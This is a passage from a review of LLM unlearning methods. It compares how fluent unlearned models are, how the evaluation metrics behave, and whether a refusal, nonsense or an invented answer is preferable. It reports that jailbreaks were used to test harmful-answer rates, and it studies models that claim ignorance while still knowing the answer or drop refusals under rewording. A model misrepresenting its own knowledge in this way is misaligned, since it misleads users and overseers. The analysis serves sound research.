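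In tests on TOFU with the small model Phi-1.5, raising $\lambda_f$ reduced the variation in leakage across samples almost to zero, with little effect on model utility. The average leakage hardly changed. When the model always picked the most likely token, its word overlap with the true answers was 0.20, compared with 0.22 for NPO alone.

The name "entropy regularization" is ambiguous, so readers have to check the sign of the term to see whether it raises or lowers the model's certainty. Scholten and colleagues use the name for a term that makes the model more certain about the forgotten topic, while Zhai and colleagues use it for the more familiar practice of discouraging overconfidence.

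Both raising and lowering entropy on the forgotten topic can prevent leaks. A model with a uniform distribution over tokens would almost never produce a true ten-token answer by chance, and a model with almost no entropy gives only its most likely answer. The risk of a leak is greatest in between, where the true answer is one of a few likely ones.

Lowering entropy is safe only if the unlearning loss has already made another answer more likely than the correct one. Otherwise, this training pushes the model toward giving the correct answer every time. Low entropy doesn't ensure fluency either, because a model that keeps repeating "always" also assigns a very high probability to its next token.

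### What the retain terms can and cannot do

All the methods that flatten the model's predictions need a retain term, since nothing in a uniform target preserves the model's other abilities. The simplest is ordinary training on the retain set, which minimises $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}[-\log p(y\mid x;\theta)]$. The main alternative is retain-KL. At each position $t$ of a retain-set answer, it compares the new model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with the original model's:

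$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t};\theta)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t};\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\right]$$

Suppose the text says that an author lives in Lyon, and the original model gave "Lyon" a probability of 0.6 and "Paris" 0.3. Ordinary training pushes the probability of "Lyon" towards 1. Retain-KL keeps both probabilities at their original values, which preserves the model's uncertainty as well as its knowledge.

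The penalty also depends on the order of the two distributions. Putting the new model first, as Yuan and colleagues do, makes the penalty especially sensitive to tokens that had very low probability under the original model. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to 1%, the penalty is about 0.15 in this order, compared with about 0.01 when the original model comes first, as in PALU.

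Despite this sensitivity, retain-KL wasn't the better choice on TOFU. On the 1% task, the ME loss had a utility of 0.51 with retain-KL and 0.73 with ordinary training. Ordinary training can repair damage because it keeps training the model on the correct answers, while retain-KL only discourages change.

Both retain terms average over the retain set, so neither includes forget-set prompts. They preserve the model's behaviour on the retain data, and on other text to the extent that it resembles that data. Any effect on answers about the forgotten topic is indirect. Under NPO, this indirect effect can help if Zhang and colleagues are right that retain examples preserve the templates of ordinary answers. The ME loss counteracts it by training the model to be uncertain about the template words too, and the model still gives some incoherent answers under both retain terms.

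Better protection of other text therefore mostly makes the model respond more differently to questions about the forgotten topic than to other questions. The ME model that repeated a Cyrillic letter on a question about Takashi Nakamura correctly identified Jordan Sinclair, whom the retain set covers, as a romance author from Kingston, Jamaica. PALU is the exception among these methods because its KL penalty applies to the ordinary words in the forget-set answers.

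### Replacing incoherent output with a refusal

Defenders of uniform targets can reply that users need never see the random tokens. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026), a program checks whether the model's output distribution is close to uniform and, if so, returns the fixed sentence "I can't answer the instruction."

One method applies the maximum-entropy idea to everything except the abilities the developer lists to keep, such as answering medical questions. The model generates text on all sorts of subjects, and training pushes its predictions on that text towards a uniform distribution. At the same time, the model gets ordinary training on medical data. The forget set is therefore everything that the medical data doesn't protect, including harmful requests that no developer thought of.

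The approach blocks harmful requests effectively. Sasaki and colleagues combined harmful questions with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The original Llama 3.2 1B gave harmful answers to these about half the time. After exclusive unlearning, it did so at most 0.3% of the time, while its average accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions fell only from 36.7% to 36.1%. Unlearning from a list of 40,000 harmful examples left the rate of harmful answers to jailbreaks above 20%, even with the same detector.

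With this method, the model loses most of its other abilities. A seven-billion-parameter model kept its medical skills but went from solving 71% of a set of school mathematics problems to fewer than 1%. Sasaki and colleagues recommend the method only for specialised products. They also found that further training on 400 ordinary instructions brought the rate of harmful answers back to about 40%.

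The detector could be useful without such sweeping forgetting. A nearly uniform distribution over 32,000 tokens has an entropy of about 10, and fluent text usually has an entropy of 1 or 2, so a detector with a threshold between them should make few mistakes. A developer could then combine the thorough forgetting that the ME loss produces with a readable refusal.

As with the refusals in *Distinguishable Deletion*, though, anyone who ran the model without the separate program would see the random tokens.

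The detector also relies on incoherent output being uncertain, so a test for uniformity would miss a long string of "always". Such a test would be hard to combine with PALU because PALU flattens only a few positions in each answer, so the average entropy might look normal even when a name had turned into nonsense.

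## How fluent the answers are under each objective

AltPO's 2024 comparison on TOFU is still the most direct test of whether a retain term is enough to keep answers about a forgotten topic fluent. Mekala and colleagues used five methods to make Llama 2 7B forget 10% of the invented authors, tuned each method's settings, and averaged results over three runs. Every method except plain gradient ascent included ordinary training on the retain set.

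In the table, forget utility is the share of answers about forgotten authors that GPT-4o mini judged sensible and consistent. Cleanness is the average score that a gibberish classifier gave the same answers. The last column gives results from the same test on a newer model.

| Method | General utility | Forget utility | Cleanness | Forget utility, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
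| Gradient ascent alone | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| DPO variant of IDK + retain training | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| AltPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The four methods with a retain term have almost the same general utility, from 0.59 to 0.64, but their forget utility ranges from 0.01 to 0.86. Gradient ascent with retain training has higher general utility than the original model's 0.62, so a developer who looked only at that measure might well choose it, but only one in a hundred of its answers about forgotten authors makes sense. Surprisingly, fluency about the remaining authors mostly doesn't carry over to the forgotten ones, even though the questions about both groups have the same form.

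NPO and AltPO are the most closely matched pair. Both use a DPO-style loss and the same kind of retain term, but AltPO also gives the model a plausible answer to prefer. The DPO variant of IDK gives it a refusal to prefer, and scores between the two. It loses points for replies like "hh alloof. hopefully." and not for coherent refusals, which the judge is instructed to count as sensible answers. NPO's cleanness of 0.72, by contrast, is far above its forget utility, so many of its answers must read like normal text but contradict the question, for instance by changing the author's name.

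The refusal target did better when the model had to forget only 1% of the authors. All of the model's replies to the 40 questions were acceptable, compared with 83% for AltPO and 65% for NPO, but its general utility dropped to 0.52.

NPO's forget utility is uncertain because Mekala and colleagues report it as 0.20 in their main results but 0.52 in a later table, with the same forget quality and general utility in both. The three runs differ by less than 0.02, so chance can't explain the gap. NPO scores below the refusal target with either figure.

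Gradient ascent alone scored 0.97 for fluency, but its forget quality was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so by TOFU's standard the model had hardly forgotten anything. Mekala and colleagues chose each method's settings by forget quality and general utility, without looking at fluency. On Llama 3.2 3B, gradient ascent produced no sensible answers. High fluency is therefore weak evidence for a method unless the model has also forgotten the material.

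### Gibberish rates on TOFU

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, found the same problem on TOFU when they counted gibberish among answers to the 400 questions of the 10% task, also with Llama 2 7B. Their own method, DareU, first trains a small classifier to guess which contributor's data an answer came from. The model then writes its own answers to forget-set questions, instead of training on refusals or written alternatives, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that the classifier doesn't trace to the forget set.

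Lu and colleagues argue that this reward, unlike gradient ascent, doesn't favour nonsense. Their example is a question about a book by Edward Patrick Sullivan, an invented author. The retain model made up a title, *The X-Ray of Shadows*, while a collapsed model repeated "keen". The classifier gave the made-up title a 0.006 probability of coming from the forget set and the repeated word 0.28, so the reward favours the title. Under the original model, the title had a log-likelihood of −1.00 and the repeated word −1.50, so an objective that pushes likelihood down favours the repeated word.

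Their other results weaken this argument. On the forget set, a model trained with gradient ascent produced only gibberish, and its answers averaged 0.013 on the classifier, compared with 0.324 for DareU's. The gradient-ascent model would therefore earn a higher reward than DareU. Something other than the reward must keep DareU's answers readable, and Lu and colleagues suggest the retain term, a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions on retain data close to the original ones. DareU also penalises large changes in the model's predictions on the forget-set answers it writes.

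The next table lists the gibberish rates with two measures of forgetting. The truth ratio rises as false answers become more likely relative to the true one. SCRUB trains the model to diverge from its original predictions on the forget set and match them on the retain set. SCRN also uses the curvature of the loss.

| Method | Gibberish | Truth ratio | Word overlap with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
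| Original model | 0% | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Retain model | 0% | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| DPO variant of IDK | 0% | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0% | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| DareU | 4.1% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| NPO, no retain term | 23.6% | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| SCRN | 10.8% | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| SCRUB | 45.3% | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 100% | 0.74 | 0.00 |

The 0% for IDK is expected, since that model has learned to say "I don't know". The 0% for gradient ascent with retain training is the best evidence that a retain term can be enough to keep answers fluent. That model's word overlap with the true answers is close to the retain model's, and it was trained without replacement text.

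But the truth ratio suggests that it forgot less than the overlap implies, because the ratio moved only about a fifth of the way from the original model's value to the retain model's. Apart from SCRN, sorting the unlearning methods by truth ratio also sorts them by gibberish. Some methods may keep answers fluent because they change the model's probabilities very little.

These rates are also less precise than they look, because Lu and colleagues don't state a criterion for gibberish alongside them. Their examples range from scattered letters to a DareU answer that some judges would accept, a list of geology books with titles like *Stones, Stones Everywhere* and the author's name misspelled.

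### Gibberish about real events

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on facts that models had learned in their original training. The models had to forget four topics one after another: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Every method had a retain term and used a retain set of more than 400 questions per topic. Some of these questions shared the form or words of the forget questions, such as one about the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest known point in the ocean.

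The table shows the share of gibberish in answers to forget-set questions, as rated by a judge model, and accuracy on the retain questions.

| Method | Gibberish, Llama 3.2 3B | Retain accuracy | Gibberish, Ministral 3 3B | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4% | 53.2% | 0.2% | 53.1% |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 84.1% | 47.4% | 94.1% | 39.9% |
| Primal-dual method (uniform target) | 79.6% | 51.8% | 58.0% | 42.2% |
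| JensUn ("No idea") | 77.2% | 50.0% | 73.2% | 47.9% |
| NPO + retain training | 25.3% | 43.3% | 12.8% | 41.4% |
| JensUn++ (full refusal) | 0.0% | 51.6% | 0.0% | 50.1% |

On Llama, the primal-dual method had the best retain accuracy of any unlearning method but still produced gibberish in four answers out of five. NPO had the worst retain accuracy and produced far less gibberish. So preserving accuracy on other questions, even with a large and varied retain set, does little to keep answers about the forgotten topic fluent. Gibberish was also only weakly related to forgetting. Llama still revealed 38% of the target facts under at least one wording of the question after gradient ascent with retain training, 29% after NPO and 14% after JensUn. Ministral revealed between 4% and 15% after the three methods that produced the most gibberish, compared with 36% after NPO. But thorough forgetting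 doesn't require gibberish, since both models revealed only 3% of the facts after JensUn++ and wrote no gibberish.

JensUn's lack of fluency is surprising, because its target is a refusal. When asked about a 2007 incident that came to define Spears's public crisis, the model trained with JensUn began its answer with "No doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani" and then repeated itself. It had apparently learned to begin with "No", as in "No idea", and then continued with a likely phrase, the name of a rock band. This is easy to understand, because JensUn's training targets repeat "No idea" to fill the length of the original answer, so the model doesn't learn from them to finish a refusal and stop. When the original answer is very short, the target may not include the whole phrase.

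JensUn++ uses a complete sentence as its training target. To get this sentence, Peleg and colleagues asked each model about things it couldn't know, such as the currency of Thalvoria, a made-up place, and used its natural reply. They added "Unfortunately" to the front of Llama's reply, so its target was "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information."

They also changed how the model learns the sentence. Half of the loss weight goes to the first token, since a model that starts to answer rarely turns back. In an 11-token refusal, the first token gets a weight of 0.5 and each of the others 0.05. Half of the training examples begin with the refusal. The rest begin with part of the true answer, so that after "Shaving her", for instance, the model learns to continue with "Unfortunately" and the rest of the refusal. To keep the forget loss from dominating early in training, JensUn++ multiplies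 it by

$$\alpha=\frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_f\rVert+\epsilon}$$

where $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses with respect to the logits and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If the forget gradient is ten times as large as the retain gradient, this shrinks it to about the same size.

When the models forgot all four topics at once instead of one after another, gibberish stayed at or below 0.1%. JensUn and JensUn++ have the same divergence and general aim, so the difference of more than 70 points must come from these changes to the target and the training, and a positive target works only if the model learns the whole reply.

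### When a better score means worse answers

Fluency can also collapse while the overall unlearning score improves. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) added a term called CLReg to SimNPO, a simplified NPO that needs no reference model. CLReg moves the model's internal representation of a forget-set question closer to that of a paraphrase and further from those of retain questions. Like NPO, the method has a retain term but no positive target.

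They varied the weight $\lambda$ of the new term and had Llama 3.2 3B answer all 400 forget-set questions of TOFU's 10% task. They scored coherence with the same gibberish classifier that Mekala and colleagues used, and measured repetition as the share of an answer's four-token sequences that match its most common one.

| Weight of CLReg ($\lambda$) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
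| Coherence | 0.868 | 0.887 | 0.781 | 0.585 | 0.481 |
| Distinct tokens | 0.927 | 0.860 | 0.613 | 0.380 | 0.280 |
| Repetition | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.228 | 0.474 | 0.618 |
| Refusal rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlearning score | 0.688 | 0.766 | 0.781 | 0.785 | 0.780 |

The unlearning score is highest at a weight of 1, where nearly half of a typical answer is the same four tokens repeated. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 increases the score by 0.004, about as much as it varies between training runs, and lowers coherence by 0.196. A weight of 0.3 looks like a much better choice because it gives most of the improvement in the score and keeps the answers about as coherent as SimNPO's.

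The score ignores this because of how it measures forgetting. For each measure $m$, such as word overlap with the true answers, it calculates how far the unlearned model has moved from the original model towards the retain model:

$$\mathrm{Prog}(m)=\min\left(1,\ \frac{|m_{\text{unlearned}}-m_{\text{original}}|}{|m_{\text{retain}}-m_{\text{original}}|}\right)$$

Lu and colleagues measured overlaps of 0.91 for the original model and 0.38 for the retain model. A model that only ever writes "keen" has an overlap of zero, so the fraction is 0.91/(0.91 − 0.38), or about 1.7. The formula caps this at 1, the maximum score, which the retain model also gets. Tang and Khanna acknowledge that their score can't detect unusable text. They point out that CLReg also made the forgotten facts harder to relearn, which gibberish alone wouldn't explain.

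Tang and Khanna searched the answers for refusal phrases and found none at any setting, even where the text had become incoherent. Training a model away from its old answer doesn't seem to be enough to make it say "I don't know". They conclude that a model trained this way needs IDK-style targets to decline politely. Liu and colleagues found that a model can learn to refuse without such targets when they averaged predictions over 20 names, but in that case the averaged predictions themselves favoured a refusal.

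### Why reverse perplexity misleads

The gibberish classifier is somewhat lenient towards repetition. Between weights of 0 and 0.5, repetition in the CLReg answers quadrupled while coherence fell only from 0.87 to 0.78. Reverse perplexity (R-PPL) is worse, because repetition improves the score. If $q$ is the second model and $y$ an answer with $T$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(y_t\mid y_{<t})\right)$$

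Suppose a model answers a question with "always" 100 times. The second model might give each of the first five words a probability of 0.01 and then, having seen the pattern, give each of the other 95 a probability of 0.99. The average surprise is then 0.24, and the perplexity is about 1.3. Original models in the ELM experiments had R-PPL scores from about 3 to about 9, so R-PPL would rate the repeated word as far more fluent than their answers. Mekala and colleagues tried R-PPL and dropped it for this reason. The problem is most serious when a model always picks its most likely token, because this encourages loops.

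In Gandikota and colleagues' results, RMU lowered the R-PPL of Llama 3 8B (not the Instruct version) from 9.1 to 4.1. The drop probably reflects dull or repetitive text rather than greater fluency. The same training cut the model's MMLU accuracy from 62.1% to 40.1%, and a model this badly damaged is unlikely to write better than before.

A high R-PPL is still a useful warning, since text to which another model assigns very low probability is often broken. A low R-PPL is weak evidence of fluency without a repetition count or a look at the answers. Treating a large difference from the retain model's R-PPL, in either direction, as a bad sign would also help.

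Mekala and colleagues similarly test whether the gibberish classifier's cleanness scores for an unlearned model have the same distribution as those for the retain model. AltPO passed on Llama 2 (p = 0.92) but failed on Llama 3.2 3B (p = 0.00003), although its answers there were nearly as clean. The test is too strict to measure fluency, because even the original Llama 2 model failed it, though the judge found all of that model's answers sensible.

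### Which comparisons are valid

The same method can look excellent in one paper and useless in another. The table shows the share of bad answers under three kinds of training that appear in several papers.

| Training | Not sensible, Mekala and colleagues | Gibberish, Lu and colleagues | Gibberish, Peleg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 99% | 0% | 84% |
| NPO | 80% | 24% | 25% |
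| Refusal target | 35% | 0% | 77% |

The first two columns come from the same benchmark and the same model, Llama 2 7B, but the length of training differs. For gradient ascent with a retain term, Lu and colleagues made one pass over the data and Mekala and colleagues made ten. Peleg and colleagues generally made 20 for each topic. The criteria also differ. Mekala and colleagues' judge marks a fluent answer as a failure if it changes an author's name, even though such an answer isn't gibberish.

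The two NPO figures are similar by coincidence. Lu and colleagues ran NPO on invented authors without a retain term, while Peleg and colleagues ran it on real events with one, using a smaller model and a different judge. The refusal row combines the DPO variant of IDK with JensUn, which has a different loss and target. Results for the primal-dual method also differ between studies. Its creators report a fluency rating of 7.7 out of 10 on TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B, while Peleg and colleagues found 80% gibberish with the 3B model on real events.

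Fluency scores can be misleading to compare even when they are measured the same way, because the models may have forgotten different amounts. Tang and Khanna report a coherence score of 0.87 for SimNPO, and Mekala and colleagues report a cleanness score of 0.41 for NPO. Both scores come from the same classifier, the same 400 questions and the same model, Llama 3.2 3B. But SimNPO had forgotten much less, with a forget quality of about 7 × 10⁻⁹ in Tang and Khanna's main experiment, compared with 0.12 for NPO in the other paper.

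Comparisons within one table are safer, and they suggest that a retain term is enough only when training is light. With longer training, the model also needs a positive target, which must be a complete reply that the loss can train the model to give. JensUn's clipped "No idea" did not meet this condition. Neither did Mekala and colleagues' plausible alternatives when combined with plain gradient ascent, which left only about half of the answers sensible. A stricter test would compare the models' answers only after every objective had produced the same amount of forgetting. None of these experiments did that, so some of the differences in fluency may reflect how far each model had moved from its starting point.

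## Whether a fluent false answer is better than a refusal or nonsense

Fluency scores don't determine what an unlearned model should say. Kim and colleagues asked several unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B for the full name of an author born in Tokyo on 30 May 1952. The correct answer, which the models were meant to forget, was Takashi Nakamura. The retain model, which had never trained on him, invented the name Hiroshi Saito, and so did the models trained with TULIP and NPO. The RMU model gave the true name, followed by a jumble of repeated names and bits of dates. A model trained with LUNAR, a method that steers activations towards a refusal, replied that the author was named Takashi, which leaks half the answer.

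Nobody defends the leaks, but people disagree about whether a model that really has forgotten Nakamura should give an invented answer such as "Hiroshi Saito", say that it doesn't know, or produce text that is obviously not an answer.

### Imitating a retain model that makes things up

Kim and colleagues prefer an invented name to a refusal. They accept that refusals may be desirable for safety, but argue that an unlearned model should behave as if it had never been trained on the data. A retain model gives a name, so they think an unlearned model should too. Mekala and colleagues similarly expect any language model to give a plausible reply that fits the question, even about people absent from its training data. They count a failure to do so as lost utility, even when the plausible reply would have been false.

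The problem with this standard is that the retain model is often wrong. On TOFU, Yuan and colleagues counted 74% of its answers about the forgotten authors as hallucinations, and the other 26% includes any lucky guesses, evasions and admissions of ignorance. The answers also sounded right, with an average word overlap of 0.41 with the true ones, and users have no way to tell which words are invented.

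Comparing models wouldn't help users spot the false answer either. Someone who doubted the name Hiroshi Saito and asked the TULIP, NPO and retain models would get the same false answer from all three, because they share a base model and produce similar guesses.

But the 74% may reflect TOFU more than retain models in general. For the 10% task, the retain model has trained on 3,600 questions about invented authors, all with direct answers, so it has learned to always answer such questions. If developers had instead trained a chatbot to admit ignorance about people it doesn't recognise, a retain version of that chatbot would presumably say "I don't know" about Nakamura, and the standard that Kim and colleagues defend would then require a refusal. Their objection therefore applies only to refusals that the original model wouldn't give when asked about someone it doesn't recognise. Peleg and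 colleagues came close to this idea when they took their refusal target from each model's natural reply to questions about things that don't exist.

Unlearning has to reproduce a retain model's lack of information, because the person or publisher has asked for that, but it is hard to see why it should also reproduce the model's habit of making up names. Training on several alternative answers, as AltPO does, makes the model less confident in any one of them, but the user still reads a single false answer.

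### What nonsense and refusals reveal

The best argument for plausible answers is that nonsense can reveal what was removed, a privacy concern that Mekala and colleagues raise. If a model writes normally about 180 authors and produces gibberish about the other 20, an outsider can tell which 20 were removed. Mekala and colleagues also suggest that gibberish makes a model more vulnerable to membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given text was in the training data.

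This argument counts against refusals as well. On TOFU's 1% task, the judge model accepted every reply from the refusal-trained model, but Mekala and colleagues' test of gibberish-classifier scores still distinguished it from the retain model (p = 0.0000066). The AltPO model passed the test (p = 0.72), and so did the NPO model (p = 0.44), although only 65% of the NPO model's answers were sensible. With only 40 answers per model, the test isn't very sensitive, but the refusals still stood out more than NPO's mixture of sense and nonsense, presumably because the retain model hardly ever refuses.

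Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested BLADE, the clamped-entropy method, on Llama 3.2 1B with six membership inference attacks, which they combined into one score. They read any positive score as showing no leakage. BLADE scored between 50 and 88. SimNPO, which had forgotten very little, scored about −99 on all three TOFU tasks, a sign that the attacks could still recognise the text it was meant to forget.

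That reading is generous, because one would expect a model that had never trained on the text to score near zero. A score of 88 suggests that the text is much less familiar to the model than unseen text normally is, and an attacker who knew to look for this could use it as a sign of removal. So the warning from Mekala and colleagues is plausible for methods that push uncertainty very high, though none of these experiments tested such an attack.

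### The case for visible nonsense

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues concede that BLADE sometimes answers forget-set questions with tokens that aren't language, but they defend this behavior. Their loss makes the model uncertain about the forgotten topic, so they consider this output an accurate reflection of the model's state, whereas a hallucination would present a guess as knowledge. They argue that for private data, copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge, a plausible wrong answer can mislead people, while people can see from an obvious non-answer that the knowledge isn't there.

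A string of unrelated tokens makes no claim, so nobody can come to believe anything false from it. But the argument for preferring nonsense also assumes that people will read it as a sign of missing knowledge. They might instead think the product is broken, or ask again until they get something readable. Neither Toufikuzzaman and colleagues nor anyone else in this dispute tested this assumption on users.

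Also, nonsense protects people only when the whole answer is nonsense. The RMU model in the Tokyo example revealed the true name before its output turned to gibberish. A passage that is fluent except for one garbled name or date could mislead readers as a hallucination does.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues add that a developer can easily convert the nonsense to "I don't know" after the model generates it. This leaves little reason to show users the nonsense, so their argument mainly supports using it as an intermediate output that a second program detects and replaces. Yuan and colleagues similarly reject only plausible falsehoods. They recommend that an unlearned model either avoid relevant content altogether, which is the purpose of their maximum-entropy loss, or admit ignorance directly.

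### Honest unlearning

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for refusal. It borrows its idea of honesty from earlier research on chatbots, which divides honesty into self-knowledge (the model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't) and self-expression (it states this consistently). The paper says an honest unlearning method must keep the model useful and honest on everything it retains. On the forget set, the method must remove the knowledge and leave a model that admits its ignorance, even when asked again.

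Under this definition, a reply about forgotten material is dishonest in any of these cases:

- The model confidently reconstructs the forgotten knowledge.
- It makes up an explanation or a substitute fact.
- It refuses once, then drops the refusal when someone rewords the question or gently presses it.

Gu and colleagues object to the made-up replacements in Who's Harry Potter, which they consider more misleading than an open admission of uncertainty. They do not have the same objection to variation in creative writing.

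The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, so a model that invents a fact because it has lost the real one counts as dishonest. "Misleading" would be a more natural word for much of this. The definition also rules out plausible answers in advance, so the experiments can measure how often a method meets it but not whether users are better off.

Gu and colleagues tested nine methods on the biosecurity part of WMDP, mainly with Zephyr-7B. One was IDK fine-tuning with the answer preservation loss (IDK+AP). RMU, its variant BLUR, and the maximum-entropy loss disturb the model's activations or predictions. The other five were gradient ascent with a retain term, NPO, SimNPO, and versions of the first two that add a technique meant to make the forgetting more robust.

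They asked each model about 1,200 questions from WMDP without answer options, both with and without an instruction to refuse when unsure. A program searched the replies for phrases such as "I don't know". When GPT-4.1-mini checked 4,000 replies, it agreed with 88% of the refusals the program had found, and the program had caught 91% of the refusals that GPT-4.1-mini found. After each refusal, a second question followed: "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" The model had to answer yes or no. The score after two rounds is

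$$\text{refusal rate}\times\frac{\text{refusals kept after the second question}}{\text{refusals to the first question}}$$

The table gives the results for Zephyr, including ReVa, the new method that Gu and colleagues propose.

| Model | Refusal rate | After the second question | Share of refusals kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 14% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% | 76% |
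| Maximum entropy + retain training | 3.58% | 3.10% | 87% |
| RMU + IDK training | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |
| RMU + ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 75% |
| BLUR + ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% | 98% |

RMU removes most of the hazardous knowledge, but the model still answers questions about it and is no more likely to admit ignorance than before. The two measured rates of admitting ignorance, 1.36% and 1.85%, are both below the program's false-positive rate of 2.3%, so the true rates could be close to zero.

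IDK training after RMU raises the refusal rate to 63.41%, but the rate falls to 26.17% when the model is then asked whether it is sure it doesn't know. Gu and colleagues conclude that the refusals are superficial. This is probably true to some extent, but the test puts IDK training at a disadvantage. According to their appendix, IDK+AP was trained on ten replies such as "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism." These replies state a policy rather than claim ignorance, so a model that gives one can consistently answer "No" to the second question. If the combination with RMU used the same replies, as seems likely, some of the drop comes from a mismatch between the training and the question.

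The second question also can't show whether the model would reveal anything, because it allows only a yes or a no. After RMU, the model has little left to reveal, so if it answers "No" it is mostly claiming knowledge it doesn't have, which is dishonest but not a leak. The scoring also adds some noise because the program treats "No." on its own as a refusal, so it may count a denial of ignorance as a continued refusal.

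### Refusals over knowledge that is still there

IDK training can mask knowledge if RMU isn't applied first. On Llama 3 8B, IDK+AP raised the refusal rate from 5.92% to 15.01%, while accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell only from 71.09% to 70.70%. When a model responds "I don't know" and then picks the right option, its response is a false statement about itself. Gu and colleagues found the same pattern on Zephyr and therefore argue that a high refusal rate is evidence of honesty only if accuracy has also fallen.

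The finding is convincing about the remaining knowledge, but it comes from a weak version of IDK training. Gu and colleagues had another model turn biology papers into training questions, with instructions to ask openly about biological weapons. WMDP's questions are mostly technical and rarely mention weapons, so it isn't surprising that the refusals seldom carried over to them. Here too, "I cannot provide information" would be true of a model that still has the information, so the charge of dishonesty fits only a model that has learned to say "I don't know".

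In a different check, Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, E, that read "I don't know" to multiple-choice questions. On Llama 3 8B, the NPO model chose E 71.01% of the time, and it chose E 71.12% of the time when they changed the text to "I like the weather in California". The model had learned to avoid the first four letters rather than to admit ignorance. In a version for Zephyr that shuffled the positions of the options, the NPO model's rate of choosing "I don't know" fell to 19.24%, close to the 20% expected from random guessing.

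### ReVa

ReVa (refusal-vector alignment) tries to make refusal part of the model's internal state. It starts from a model already trained with RMU. Gu and colleagues wrote 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith from Springfield, Illinois, and put a long instruction to admit uncertainty before each. They recorded the model's activations at the last token before its reply, then averaged them over the 20 questions to get one vector per layer, the refusal direction $r$.

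Training then pushes the activations on hazardous text towards that direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ReVa}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t(x)-c\,r\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h_t(x)$ is the activation at token $t$ in the chosen layer, $T$ is the length of the text, and $c$ sets how far training pushes the activations. RMU's forget term is the same but uses a random direction in place of ReVa's $r$. A heavily weighted retain term limits changes to activations on ordinary text from Wikipedia. Training takes at most 150 steps and changes one weight matrix in each layer it updates. The model learns to refuse questions even though it trains only on biology papers and this ordinary text, with no written refusals.

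ReVa's first refusal rate, 60.86%, is slightly lower than that of IDK training, but its rate after the second question, 45.42%, is much higher. Gu and colleagues compared four of the model's 32 layers in detail. Layer 15 produced slightly more refusals than layer 18, but the model kept its refusals most often with layer 18. When combined with BLUR, ReVa kept nearly all its refusals.

ReVa is also much faster than IDK+AP, taking 5.91 minutes on two A6000 graphics cards compared with 210.66 minutes. Even if the 4.03 minutes for RMU have to be added, the total is about a twentieth of the time for IDK+AP. Much of the difference comes from IDK+AP's longer training, which made five passes over thousands of questions.

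In a longer test with natural rewordings of the question, the refusal rate fell from 63.98% in the first round to 51.52%, 41.20%, 31.78% and 25.49% in the next four. Gu and colleagues present this as a slow decline and say they don't claim resistance to a determined attacker. But an ordinary user doesn't need to be especially determined to ask five times, and by then the model refuses only about a quarter of the questions.

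When Gu and colleagues applied ReVa to the original model without RMU, the model refused 2.43% of questions and answered 64.73% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, almost exactly the original score. They describe this as superficial refusal, although it almost never refused. ReVa alone therefore neither removes nor hides the knowledge. Kim and colleagues found something similar with LUNAR, which also steers towards refusal. It lowered Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions only from 64.7% to 55.3%, whereas TULIP lowered it to 37.0%. LUNAR's wording on TOFU was also erratic. For example, the model replied "Author1" when asked for the name of an author from Cape Town.

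ReVa doesn't solve the multiple-choice problem either. In the comparison of layers, the ReVa model chose "I don't know" for 3.18% of questions and the irrelevant sentence for 3.50%. The model seems to have learned to refuse when it answers in prose while still guessing on multiple-choice questions.

The scores for honesty on retained knowledge improved, but they are harder to interpret. The share of its own answers that a model rates as reasonable when asked rose from 88% to 91%. A model that always answered yes would score 100%. The other score, which measures how well accuracy holds up when every worked example in the prompt has the answer A, rose from 53 to 71 out of 100. Gu and colleagues don't explain why training on biology papers should raise this second score.

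### Private facts

For a person who has asked a company to delete their data, a fluent false answer is probably worse than a refusal or nonsense. It may damage their reputation, and it can also affect someone else with the same name. Hiroshi Saito is a common Japanese name, and a detail invented about one Hiroshi Saito can easily be true of another.

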